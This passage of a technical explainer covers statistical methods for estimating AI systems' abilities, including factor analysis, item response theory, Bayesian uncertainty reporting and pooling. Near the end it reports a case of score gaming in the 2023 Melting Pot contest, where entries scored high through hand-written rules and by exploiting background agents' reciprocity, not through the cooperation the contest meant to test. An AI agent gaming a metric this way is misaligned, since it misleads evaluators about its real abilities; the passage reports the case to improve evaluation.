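The simulation is also weaker evidence for profiles this uneven, because the synthetic agents' abilities were all between 1.08 and 4.60, and 18 of the 48 real estimates are outside that range. Sharing an intercept helped less with the real systems, raising the effective number of separate abilities from 2.8 to only 5.2. Some individual estimates are surprising. GPT-5-nano passed more questions than GPT-4o-mini (56% against 49%), but its estimated language ability is 2.7 levels lower. That gap may be unreliable, because so few questions are above level 2 for language.

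Comparing one ability with another also assumes that a level means the same on both demand scales, which Prunty and colleagues do not claim. Averaged over the six systems, object permanence is only 0.9 levels below instrumental reasoning, so a mismatch of one level between the scales could change which ability is weakest. Semantic memory is 1.5 levels above social cognition, so their order is somewhat more certain. Semantic memory is also 5.3 levels above object permanence, and a plausible mismatch could not reverse that order, although the exact size of the gap means little.

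*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes to make the scales comparable by tying them to human results. The method starts from questions with known human success rates, uses a language model to help estimate what share of the world's population would pass each one, and converts those shares into difficulty levels. A given level would then be about equally hard for people on every scale. This would give a clear meaning to the claim that a system is better at remembering facts than at object permanence, but it would not help separate two abilities when tasks that demand more of one also demand more of the other.

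Comparing systems on the same ability doesn't require different abilities to share a scale, because every system answered the same questions with the same ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead in action planning, at 4.25 against 2.37 for the next system, is therefore better supported than most comparisons between abilities within one system's profile, although it still relies on the shared intercept.

### Designing a battery

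An evaluator who wants to separate abilities should choose tasks by their combinations of demands, not just by the range of levels for each ability. A few hundred questions that need a lot of planning and little spatial reasoning, plus a few hundred that need the opposite, would separate those two abilities better than thousands of questions that need both. To find the limit of a system's semantic memory, the battery would need simply worded questions about very obscure facts, with no planning required, because otherwise some weaker ability will usually cause the failure first.

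The evaluator can test the design before running any real system by simulating agents with ability profiles at least as uneven as those they expect to find. If the analysis can't recover a difference between two abilities from the simulated results, the evaluator can add tasks that separate them or report the two as one. Burden and colleagues also suggest first estimating each ability from simpler subsets of tasks, then moving on to tasks that combine several abilities. To compare new systems with old ones, the evaluator would need to keep some of the same systems in every analysis, so that a change in the group doesn't move the common reference point.

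## Can the abilities be found without rating the tasks first?

A measurement layout can only use tasks that someone has rated, and mistakes in the ratings distort the ability estimates. Factor analysis and multidimensional item response theory need no ratings. They use the results of many agents to estimate each agent's abilities and, at the same time, how much each task depends on them.

### Weights instead of ratings

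Factor analysis assumes that each test score is a weighted sum of a few unobserved abilities, plus an error:

score = weight₁ × ability₁ + weight₂ × ability₂ + … + error

Each test has its own weights (often called loadings), which are the same for every test-taker, and each test-taker has its own abilities. The error covers whatever is peculiar to one test, such as a confusing answer format.

Suppose three tests depend on a single ability, and we measure the scores and the ability in standard deviations. The model predicts that the correlation between any two tests is the product of their weights. Say tests 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.72, tests 1 and 3 have 0.45, and tests 2 and 3 have 0.40. The weight of test 1 must be the square root of 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40, which is 0.9, and the other two weights are 0.8 and 0.5. The analyst gets these weights from the correlations alone, without judging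 what the tests demand. With more tests, one ability usually can't reproduce all the correlations, so the analyst adds a second or a third.

Multidimensional item response theory applies the same idea to single passes and failures:

P(pass) = logistic(weight₁ × ability₁ + weight₂ × ability₂ − difficulty)

To fit this compensatory rule, a program can start from a rough guess at the abilities and find the weights and difficulties that best explain the results. It then re-estimates the abilities using those weights, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

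A task's weight for an ability describes how strongly that ability affects the result, not how much of it the task demands. Difficulty is a single number for the whole task. Some versions give each task a difficulty for each ability, but *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that the results can't determine these separately. If a task has weights of 1 and 1, raising its first difficulty by one and lowering its second by one leaves every prediction the same. The results can therefore show that memory and language both matter for a task, but not that the task needs a lot of memory and only a little language.

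### Why the axes can be rotated

The abilities have a similar problem. If we plot each agent as a point, with one ability on each of two axes, the predictions depend only on where the agents lie relative to the tasks. We can therefore rotate the axes to any angle without changing the predictions, as long as we rotate the weights with them.

For example, take two agents and three tasks, and turn the axes by about 37 degrees:

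new value on axis 1 = 0.8 × old value on axis 1 + 0.6 × old value on axis 2

new value on axis 2 = −0.6 × old value on axis 1 + 0.8 × old value on axis 2

| | Old axis 1 | Old axis 2 | New axis 1 | New axis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities of agent A | 2 | 1 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Abilities of agent B | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Weights of an algebra task | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Weights of a map-reading task | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
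| Weights of a task that needs both | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

For agent A on the algebra task, the weighted sum was 1 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 2. With the new axes it is 0.8 × 2.2 + (−0.6) × (−0.4) = 1.76 + 0.24 = 2. The two versions also give equal sums for every other pair of agent and task, so they can't be told apart with any amount of data.

But the two versions describe the agents very differently. With the old axes, an evaluator would probably call the abilities "algebra" and "map reading", and say that A is better at algebra and B is better at map reading. With the new axes, the task that needs both abilities depends almost entirely on axis 1, so the evaluator might call that axis "general problem solving" and conclude that the agents are about equally good at it.

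Analysts often choose the angle by a rule that prefers each test to have one large weight and several small ones. This makes the axes easier to interpret, but real abilities need not fit that pattern. Analysts can instead decide in advance which tasks depend on which abilities and fix the other weights at zero. They call this a confirmatory analysis, and call an analysis with free weights exploratory. A confirmatory analysis requires some human judgement about the tasks, but deciding whether a task needs an ability is easier than giving a rating from 0 to 5.

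### Four axes for AI systems and people

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which follows the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to combine many benchmark scores into one number for each AI model. A single number works poorly for comparing models with people, because most people do almost perfectly on some abstract puzzles and close to chance on hard science questions, while many models do the opposite.

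Around September 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab extended the index to four abilities. It treated nine groups of people, ranging from average people to committees of experts, as extra test-takers. The lab's Bayesian model uses the compensatory formula with positive weights and raises the bottom of the curve to the score expected from guessing.

The main difficulty was missing data. Scores existed for only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and the average test-taker had about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. When the lab ran the sampler several times without further assumptions, the runs split between two sets of axes. Requiring positive weights had not been enough to determine the axes. That requirement would rule out the new axes in the table above, where one weight is −0.6, but if every benchmark depends a little on every ability, the axes can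 still turn somewhat before any weight becomes negative.

The lab added two priors about the order of the test-takers:

- **People:** On every axis, domain experts rank level with or above skilled generalists, and committees rank level with or above their individual members. This is a strict rule that the data can't override, but it says nothing about the size of the gaps.
- **Model families:** Each release in a series, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus models, is probably better than the one before, and the expected gain grows with the time between them. The data can override this.

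An ordering helps to fix the axes. Suppose we add an agent C to the example, with abilities of 3 and 1 on the old axes. C is at least as good as A on both. On the new axes, C has 3.0 and −1.0, so it's worse than A on the second. If we know that C is at least as good as A at everything, we can reject the new axes.

The lab compared versions by how well they predicted scores left out of the fit. The table gives each version's total log probability for those scores minus the final version's, with standard errors, so a negative number means the version predicted worse than the final one.

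| Version | Sets of axes found | Left-out prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One axis | 1 | −1,000 ± 33 |
| Four axes, no ordering | 2 | −107 ± 18 |
| Four axes, people ordered | 2 | −109 ± 17 |
| Three axes, both orderings | 2 | −191 ± 14 |
| Four axes, both orderings | 1 | 0 |

This is strong evidence that one axis is too few, but much weaker evidence that the final axes point in the right directions. Ordering the people did not improve prediction, so the gain over the version with no ordering came from the prior on model families. That prior assumes that new releases are better than old ones. This is usually true, so assuming it would help fill in a sparse table whichever way the axes point.

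The lab named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it and on little else.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | abstract puzzles, such as ARC-AGI | above average people, below experts |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | science and mathematics questions, such as GPQA | above every group |
| Agentic Capabilities | long tasks, such as SWE-Bench Pro | about level with skilled generalists |
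| Legacy QA | older question sets, such as BoolQ | below people, but not tested recently |

The last axis is the most doubtful as an ability because it may partly separate old tests from new ones. Developers had not run any model released after mid-2024 on the eight benchmarks that define it most purely, so no leading model had a score on any of them.

The lab also tried the non-compensatory product rule, but that version did not converge, meaning the sampler never settled on a stable answer. A version between the two rules converged only under heavy constraints and made worse predictions. These results are weak evidence that the abilities compensate for each other, because product models are harder to estimate.

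The lab also fitted average scores for whole benchmarks, and averages can hide the rule that strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another on a single question. If half of a benchmark's questions need only algebra and half need only map reading, strength in one raises the average and makes up for weakness in the other.

All ten runs of the final version found the same axes, but four of them placed the human groups an average of 2.7 units lower on Agentic Capabilities and 0.7 higher on Fluid Intelligence than the other six did. Both sets of positions fit the scores equally well. The best models have passed average people on Fluid Intelligence in the six runs, but not in the other four. Averaging the ten runs would hide this disagreement. The human positions on the agentic axis are especially uncertain because they depend on only a few measurements.

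### An ability, or just the size of the model?

Larger language models tend to do better than smaller ones at almost everything, so a factor analysis may find a general factor that mostly reflects size. An earlier study of 591 models found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance in benchmark results, and called it "Artificial General Ability". In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns argues that factors like this are stand-ins for size, and proposes a "structured capabilities model" to separate ability from size.

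Kearns fitted a plain factor model with five factors to the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of reasoning questions. One factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance and had the largest weight on 15 of the 19 sets. Model size, measured as usual by the number of parameters, explained 47% of the variation in this factor.

The structured model treats size as a cause of abilities:

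ability = weight × log(number of parameters) + remainder

Because of the remainder, two models of the same size can have different abilities. Kearns also corrected each score for guessing and converted it to a logistic scale, on which going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. In the resulting model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, so no single factor dominated any longer.

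Kearns credits this to the inclusion of size, but the change to a logistic scale seems to have removed the dominant factor. A model with that scale and no information about size found nearly the same factors, with shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. The shares also depend on how the analyst rotates the axes, so they are a poor test of whether a general ability exists. Size explains only part of the overlap between the question sets, whose average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns adjusted for size.

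Adding size improved two standard measures of fit that penalize complexity. On the logistic scale, for example, the Akaike information criterion fell from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better). Some improvement is unsurprising, though, because the structured model also uses the size of every language model. On measures that don't penalize complexity, the structured model fitted slightly worse than the plain model.

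Kearns then compared the predictions of factor analysis with those of observational scaling laws, which compress benchmark scores into a few numbers and use them to predict other scores. Unlike factor analysis, observational scaling laws don't account for errors specific to one benchmark. Kearns left out each of the 19 question sets in turn and estimated abilities from the other 18. He used the lowest 80% of scores on the missing set to learn how scores depended on those abilities, then predicted the top 20%.

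| Method | Average squared error | 
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.16 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.47 |
| Size alone | 3.56 |

The structured model beat the scaling laws on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference between their averages is not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of that difference comes from a single set, which tests working out when events happened. Both methods did much better than size alone, which is good evidence that the scores contain information about abilities beyond size.

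A factor that rises with model size can still be an ability. If making models larger improves their reasoning, a good measure of reasoning should rise with size. But a factor on which every benchmark has a large weight, like any single overall score, does little to explain a particular failure.

### Few models, and many of them related

Tests for people often have thousands of test-takers and a few dozen questions, while AI benchmarks tend to have thousands of questions and perhaps a hundred models. Each question's weights and difficulty have to be estimated from those models' answers, so these estimates improve only with more models, although more questions improve the estimate of each model's abilities.

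In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six language model benchmarks. They found that the classical estimation methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable rankings and question estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed.

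Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) show in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* how large the errors can be with real data. They split up to 192 models into two halves and estimated each question's weight separately in each half. On one benchmark, the 25 questions with the largest weights in one half kept only 28% of that weight in the other half. On another benchmark, the figure was 38%. A question that by chance splits a small group perfectly into strong and weak models gets a very large weight. Adding priors that make extreme values unlikely raised the two figures to 68% and 76%.

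Testing thousands of models may not solve the problem, because many entries on public leaderboards are adaptations of the same few base models. A hundred models that inherit the same tendencies provide much less information than a hundred independent ones. A factor might then separate families of models rather than levels of an ability.

Another approach is to get more information from each model. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, use the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer. A model that assigns it 0.95 and one that assigns it 0.40 may both answer correctly, but the first result is stronger evidence of ability. In their simulations, the error in the question estimates fell with the square root of the number of models, so halving the error took four times as many models. When they started with 100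 models that had only right-or-wrong results, adding 50 models with probabilities made the question estimates slightly more precise than adding 100 models without them.

That gain depends on the assumption that probabilities and right-or-wrong answers have the same average, but this assumption failed on real data. For 22 models with both kinds of record, the right-or-wrong answers tended to give higher ability estimates. Many companies also don't publish the probabilities, and models that reason before answering don't provide them in a usable form. So far, the method estimates only one ability at a time.

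*Latency-Response Theory Model* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the length of a model's written reasoning. Across more than 80 models and four sets of mathematics problems, more able models tended to write longer reasoning, so length helps make the estimate of ability more precise. But the method would somewhat overestimate the ability of a weak model that had learned to write at length.

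In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) ran all 65 of their models on all 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, so no data were missing. Their formula has one general ability that affects every question, plus three others with estimated weights. To keep the estimates stable with so few models, they pull the fit towards the general ability alone.

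After fitting the questions on 55 models, the method can test a new model with few questions. After each answer, it picks the question that should most reduce the uncertainty of its predictions. With 16 questions, it predicted a new model's average scores on 112 tasks that the model had not been tested on, with an average error below 7 percentage points. Taking the length of questions and answers into account cut the text needed for that accuracy by about 85%.

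This makes it practical to test more models, but it doesn't show that the four dimensions are separate abilities. Rotating the axes wouldn't change the predictions, so their accuracy isn't evidence for one set of names over another.

### When a factor deserves a name

Besides having a plausible label, a factor should improve predictions of held-out results, and its meaning should not depend on an arbitrary rotation. The analyst should also be able to rule out more mundane explanations for it, such as the age of the tests or how they were scored.

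In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, measure a single tendency to refuse such requests, as evaluators might assume. (Refusal is a tendency, not an ability, but the statistics are the same.) They compared statistical models of the results of 81 language models on 398 requests. The last column converts their measure of error into the typical probability that each statistical model gave to the actual result.

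| Model of the results | Dimensions | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| One factor | 1 | 0.63 |
| One factor, with a minimum chance of passing | 1 | 0.72 |
| Exploratory, weights free | 2 to 10 | about 0.75 |
| Confirmatory, by type of request | 3 | 0.77 |
| Confirmatory, by subject of request | 7 | 0.77 |

One dimension was clearly too few, but the exploratory models did not show how many dimensions there are or what they mean. The confirmatory model with three factors predicted better than any exploratory model, although it gave each request a nonzero weight on only one factor. Its factors were direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Fixing the other weights at zero probably helped because it left fewer numbers to estimate from only 81 language models.

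There is good reason to treat copyright as a separate factor. Its correlations with the other two factors were only 0.45 and 0.60, plausibly because a language model can only reproduce a text it has memorised. The case for separating direct from contextual requests is weaker. Those two factors had a correlation of 0.79, and splitting them improved prediction only slightly once Stewart and colleagues had removed the copyright requests.

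Factor names are less reliable when the analyst chooses them after seeing the factors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed eight safety benchmarks and found three factors, which explained 77% of the variance between models. They called one factor "contextual harm", but one of the two benchmarks that define it, AdvBench, consists of plain harmful requests. Those two benchmarks are also the only ones of the eight scored by searching the answers for set phrases, so the factor may partly reflect the scoring method.

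New tasks test an axis's name better than the tasks that suggested it. If the lab's Fluid Intelligence axis represents an ability to solve unfamiliar puzzles, new puzzles that need no specialist knowledge should have a large weight on it, even in a format none of the original benchmarks used. Equally hard questions about obscure facts should have almost no weight on it.

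## How is each agent's ability reported, with its uncertainty?

A Bayesian model gives the evaluator thousands of draws from the posterior, each a plausible ability profile for the agent. Readers of an evaluation need something shorter, such as a mean and a standard deviation for each ability. Any such summary leaves out information, some of which matters for comparing agents or deciding how to use them.

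### Checking the draws first

Before summarising the draws, evaluators check that the sampler explored the whole posterior. They count divergences and calculate R-hat, which compares the variation across all the chains with the variation within each one. R-hat is close to 1 if chains that started in different places converged to the same distribution. Successive draws resemble each other, so evaluators also estimate the effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would be equally informative.

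*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for analysing evaluation results, recommends an R-hat close to 1.00, at least as many effective draws as one chain contains, and ideally no divergences. *Beyond the high score* reports four chains of 4,000 draws for each entry in the Melting Pot contest, with effective sample sizes above 7,000 for the centre of every posterior and above 4,300 for the tails.

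Prunty and colleagues' posterior was harder to sample. R-hat reached 1.013, and for the worst-sampled ability, 8,000 draws were equivalent to only about 350 independent ones. Both values narrowly miss the common guideline of an R-hat below 1.01 and at least 400 effective draws. The shortfall hardly affects the means, since a posterior standard deviation of 0.5 and 350 effective draws give a random error of about 0.03. The ends of the intervals are less precise because few draws fall there.

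The evaluator should disclose any fit that fails the checks. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) reports that one of 100 repeated fits still failed after a retry, and that the summary uses only the other 99.

Sometimes the chains settle on different answers. Suppose two chains put an ability near 1 and two put it near 4, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. Pooling the draws gives 2.5 ± 1.5, although no chain sampled values near 2.5. If longer runs don't resolve the disagreement, the evaluator should report each answer separately, with its fit to the results, and say which conclusions hold under both. The share of chains that reach an answer depends partly on where the chains started, so it can't be read as the answer's probability. For example, six of the ten runs of the four-axis index agreed on where to place the human groups, but that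 doesn't make their answer 60% likely.

### Summarising one ability

Burden and colleagues give Juohmaru's navigation ability as 2.50 ± 1.08, a posterior mean and standard deviation. If the posterior is roughly normal, this implies the following ranges:

| Probability that the ability is in the range | Standard deviations either side of the mean | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 1.00 | 1.42 to 3.58 |
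| 90% | 1.64 | 0.72 to 4.28 |
| 94% | 1.88 | 0.47 to 4.53 |
| 95% | 1.96 | 0.38 to 4.62 |

Reports need to state the level of each interval because several are in use. ArviZ, the library that PyMC users usually use for summaries, long defaulted to 94% as a reminder that the choice is arbitrary. A reader who mistakes "2.50 ± 1.08" for a 95% interval will think the estimate is about twice as precise as it is.

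A mean and standard deviation can also hide the shape of the posterior. Sparklemotion's navigation ability is 0.40 ± 0.38, and abilities on this scale cannot be negative, so the posterior must have a longer tail on the right. An exponential distribution with a mean of 0.40 has nearly the same standard deviation, but it peaks at 0 and has a median of 0.28. Its equal-tailed 95% interval, which cuts off 2.5% at each end, runs from 0.01 to 1.48, while its 95% HDI runs from 0 to 1.20. The HDI describes this distribution better because the equal-tailed interval excludes 0, the most probable value.

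The median better represents a typical draw from a skewed posterior, but the mean is more affected by the small chance that the ability is much higher. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) prefers means for benchmark scores for a similar reason, because medians hide what happens in the tails.

Means and HDIs also depend on the scale. Prunty and colleagues report abilities as logarithms, with Gemini 3.1 Pro's language ability at 5.03 ± 0.41. If that posterior is normal, the median on the original scale is exp(5.03) = 153, but the mean is 166. The ends of an equal-tailed interval can be converted directly, but the HDI must be recomputed from the converted draws.

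### Repeated attempts

An uncertainty interval will be too narrow if the statistical model counts the same evidence several times. Luettgau and colleagues ran language models about ten times per task on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. On most tasks, the attempts either all passed or all failed. Suppose a language model passes half the tasks. If we treat its 1,650 attempts as independent, the standard error of its success rate is 1.2 percentage points. But if attempts at the same task always agree, there are only 165 independent results, and the standard error is 3.9 points. Luettgau and colleagues estimated that a statistical model would predict new data more accurately if it gave each task its own success rate.

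The intervals in *Beyond the high score* may be too narrow. Most entries have 16 results for each of 51 scenarios, but the model has no term for effects specific to a scenario. According to the paper, some abilities may have broad posteriors because few scenarios test them. Adding such a term would probably make those posteriors even broader.

### Abilities that are known together but not separately

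Separate intervals for each ability leave out how the estimates vary together. Take the self-driving car whose roads were foggiest where they were bendiest. Suppose its abilities for fog and for bends are each 3.0 ± 0.8, with a correlation of −0.95 across the draws. The uncertainty about their sum is:

SD(sum)² = SD₁² + SD₂² + 2 × correlation × SD₁ × SD₂

This gives a sum of 6.0 ± 0.25. Subtracting the last term instead of adding it gives a difference of 0 ± 1.6. Someone who saw only the two estimates of 3.0 ± 0.8 and assumed they were independent would calculate an uncertainty of 1.1 for both the sum and the difference.

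For each of the six systems, Prunty and colleagues found the ability whose estimate correlated most strongly with that of object permanence. They report that the absolute value of this correlation averaged 0.73 across the systems, compared with 0.66 for instrumental reasoning and 0.61 for action planning. These figures omit the sign, which affects the uncertainty in the difference between two abilities. If two abilities each have a standard deviation of 0.15, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.11 when the correlation is 0.73, but 0.28 when it is −0.73. An evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by publishing the signed correlations or the draws themselves.

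### Did the data or the prior supply the answer?

Contraction measures how much the results narrowed the prior:

contraction = 1 − posterior variance / prior variance

It is 0 if the results left the uncertainty unchanged and approaches 1 as they pin the ability down. These are the values for some of the arena agents:

| Agent and ability | Prior SD | Posterior SD | Contraction |
|---|---|---|---|
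| Trrrrr, vision | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| Juohmaru, navigation | 1.53 | 1.08 | 0.50 |
| Juohmaru, vision | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| cocel, vision | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.14 |

A report should say that the tasks did not measure cocel's vision well.

However, an ability estimate can have high contraction even when its absolute level comes from the prior rather than the data. In Prunty and colleagues' model, only the prior determines the overall level of the 48 estimates. Each ability has a separate prior with a standard deviation of 0.8, so the average of all 48 has a prior standard deviation of about 0.8 / √48 = 0.12. The smallest posterior standard deviations in the study are also 0.12, which gives a contraction of 0.98. The shared uncertainty about the overall level probably also accounts for much of the correlation between the most precise estimates, which would make those correlations positive.

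A more direct test is to change the prior and refit the model. With a prior mean of 2 instead of 3, all 48 estimates should fall by about 1, and the differences between them should stay nearly the same.

### Comparing two agents

Suppose a second agent, fitted separately from Juohmaru, has a navigation ability of 3.82 ± 0.85. The difference between the two agents' abilities has a mean of 1.32 and a standard deviation of √(1.08² + 0.85²) = 1.37. Under a normal distribution, the probability that this difference is above zero, and so that the second agent is the better navigator, is 0.83.

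With posterior draws, the evaluator can compare two agents without assuming a normal distribution. They pair each draw of one agent's ability with a draw of the other's and count how often the second is higher. If the model estimated both agents together, the two values in a pair should come from the same draw, so that uncertainty about anything the agents share, such as an intercept, cancels. *Evaluating Predictive Models of Student Success* (2018) compares predictive models similarly, using the posterior of their average difference.

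Luettgau and colleagues instead compare models by checking whether their 95% HDIs overlap. They conclude that two models differ if the intervals are separate, and that the models perform equally if one interval is entirely inside the other. They call a partial overlap inconclusive. Separate intervals are strong evidence of a difference. On DS-1000, a set of programming problems, GPT-4o's interval was 0.47 to 0.53 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 0.34 to 0.40, so GPT-4o was almost certainly better.

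The other two parts of the rule are unreliable. Abilities of 3.0 ± 0.5 and 4.6 ± 0.5 have overlapping 95% intervals, but if the estimates are independent, the second agent is better with probability 0.99. If two agents have abilities of 3.0 ± 0.2 and 3.0 ± 1.0, the first interval is entirely inside the second, but the probability that the abilities are within half a unit of each other is only 0.38. The second interval is wide because the evaluator knows little about that agent, which is not evidence that the two are equal. To claim equivalence, an evaluator should choose the largest difference that would be unimportant and report the probability that the true difference is smaller.

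### Ranking many agents

Sorting agents by their posterior means hides how uncertain the order is. The evaluator can get a distribution for each agent's rank by sorting the agents within every posterior draw and counting how often each one comes first, second and so on.

In Prunty and colleagues' results, o4-mini has the highest estimate for semantic memory at 6.34, but three other systems are within 0.22 of it and the standard deviations are about 0.4. If the estimates are independent and normal, the probability that o4-mini is the best of the six is only about 0.36. Gemini 3.1 Pro's first place in action planning is much more certain. Its lead of 1.88 is about five times the standard deviation of the difference, so it would rank first in nearly every draw from the estimated distributions.

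Rankings based on success rates have the same problem. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Don't Pass@k* that a common measure of reasoning performance often gives unstable rankings with few attempts. They propose ranking language models by the posterior of each model's success probability, with credible intervals to help judge which differences are real.

### Borrowing information from other agents

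Burden and colleagues fitted each agent alone. The alternative is partial pooling, which treats agents as members of a group and pulls each estimate toward the group's mean. If the agents' true scores and the measurement errors are both normal, the formula is:

weight = spread² / (spread² + error²)

estimate = weight × agent's score + (1 − weight) × group mean

The spread is the standard deviation of true scores across agents, and the error is the standard error of this agent's score. Suppose the group mean is 60, the spread is 10, and an agent scores 80 with a standard error of 10. The weight is then 10² / (10² + 10²) = 0.5, and the estimate is 60 + 0.5 × (80 − 60) = 70. If more tasks cut the standard error to 5, the weight would be 0.8 and the estimate 76. With a standard error of 20, the weight would be 0.2 and the estimate 64.

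This pull toward the mean, called shrinkage, helps when there are many similar agents and few results for each. The top scorer among 68 agents was probably somewhat lucky as well as good, and shrinkage corrects for that on average. The model estimates the group mean and spread together with the individual abilities.

Shrinkage is harmful when an agent doesn't belong with the others. If the agent that scored 80 uses a new training method and its true score is 80, pooling understates it by ten points. That could be a serious mistake in an evaluation looking for dangerous abilities, where the unusual agent is the one that matters. Evaluators can expose such cases by reporting the unpooled score next to the pooled one. They can also use a group distribution with heavier tails, which shrinks extreme scores less.

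The prior on the spread between domains also affects the estimates. Luettgau and colleagues pool Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on coding and reasoning, using a prior that puts this spread at around 0.1 on the logistic scale. The success rates were 0.47 on coding and 0.84 on reasoning, a gap of about 1.8 on that scale. With 1,257 coding and 6,768 reasoning questions, the data far outweighed the prior. With only 20 questions in each domain, the same prior would make the two estimates almost equal. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the framework particularly for small samples, where evaluators most need to check this prior.

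Later work with the HiBayES package supports some form of pooling. According to *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), methods that ignore how results are grouped can produce spurious differences between models. On a benchmark for agents, pooled estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were only a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data as estimates from resampling whole groups of results. Some of that stability is expected, since shrinkage steadies estimates whether or not it makes them more accurate.

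### Using whole draws in later decisions

An evaluator calculating another quantity from the abilities should compute it for each draw, then summarise the results. This preserves the skew and correlations that a table of means and standard deviations would lose.

Prunty and colleagues estimated how well each system suits 18 types of work. They asked 410 employees which abilities matter for each type, and used the answers as weights in an average of a system's abilities. They calculated this average for each posterior draw, and also varied the weights at random to reflect the limited number of respondents. When they mapped types of work by importance and suitability, they generally labelled a type only if it had at least a 0.75 probability of being in the quadrant shown.

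To compare systems, however, they counted how many of the 15 pairs had 95% intervals that did not overlap. For coding, they counted 10 pairs when they treated the weights as exact, but only 2 when they included uncertainty about the weights, because only about 20 respondents had rated coding. The second count probably exaggerates the doubt about which system is better. The true weights are the same for both systems, so much of that uncertainty would cancel if the evaluator compared the two systems within each draw.

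Draws also help with decisions that depend on a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a rule that raises concern when a model answers more than 25% of a benchmark correctly, and ask whether 24.9% is really harmless and 25.1% risky. The posterior gives the probability that the true rate is above the threshold, which the evaluator can weigh against how bad each mistake would be. If the estimate is 22 ± 3%, this probability is 0.16. If missing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the evaluator should act whenever the probability exceeds 1/11, or about 0.09, and so should act on this model even though its estimated rate is below 25%.

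## Can an agent score high without the ability being tested?

An agent can score high without the ability being tested. The winner of the 2023 Melting Pot contest is an example. Teams submitted agents to play games in groups, and the organisers wanted to reward those that cooperate well with strangers. But *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning team had written a fixed set of rules for each game, and that entries with high scores often left the other players worse off. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić and colleagues later fitted a measurement layout to the results to estimate which cooperative abilities the entries had.

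### The contest

The contest used four games:

- **Clean Up:** apples grow only if someone cleans the river, but cleaning earns no points.
- **Allelopathic Harvest:** berries ripen faster when one colour dominates, but players prefer different colours.
- **Prisoner's Dilemma:** players collect resources that count as cooperation or defection, then interact in pairs.
- **Territory:** players claim walls for points, and can destroy walls or eliminate each other.

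Each of the 51 scenarios in the final evaluation combined one game with background agents that the teams had never seen. An entry's agents were the majority in some scenarios ("residents") and the minority in others ("visitors"). The entry's score was the average number of points earned by its own agents only, rescaled to make results from different games comparable.

The contest tested how well agents adapt to new partners, not to new surroundings, so teams could practise on the four games as much as they liked. This made hand-written rules practical. The winning team watched its agents play and kept adjusting the rules where the agents did badly. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, the team's agents began Territory with a fixed sequence of turns and shots. If a neighbour did not perform the same sequence, they treated it as an outsider. In the Prisoner's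 Dilemma, they preferred the resources that count as defection, and none of the rules the appendix describes for that game depends on a partner's earlier behaviour.

Trivedi and colleagues watched videos of the top entries. In one Territory scenario, two agents from the same entry eliminated the only background agent and then shared the land. In one Clean Up scenario, the background agents would clean the river once another player started. One entry's agents lined up to recognise each other, got the background agents cleaning, and then ate apples themselves. Their high score came from the background agents' reciprocity rather than their own.

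### A model with a base chance

The organisers had marked each of 16 cooperation demands as present or absent in each scenario. Tešić and colleagues dropped three that were present in exactly the same scenarios as another demand, and six more that were not associated with lower scores. The remaining seven were visiting, following conventions, reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching, time pressure and "prosocial newcomers".

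Most entries had played each scenario 80 times. The scores showed no trend across episodes, so the researchers averaged them in blocks of five, which gave 16 scores per scenario. Eight weaker entries had played each scenario only 20 times, so they had four scores per scenario. The researchers then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

The layout gives each entry seven abilities and a base chance, all between 0 and 1. Each demand contributes one factor, and the model multiplies the factors because it treats the abilities as non-compensatory:

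factor = ability if the demand is present, base chance if it is absent

expected score = factor₁ × factor₂ × … × factor₇

Suppose an entry has a base chance of 0.9. In a scenario with none of the seven demands, its expected score is 0.9⁷ = 0.48. If one demand is present and the entry's ability for it is 0.5, the expected score falls to 0.9⁶ × 0.5 = 0.27.

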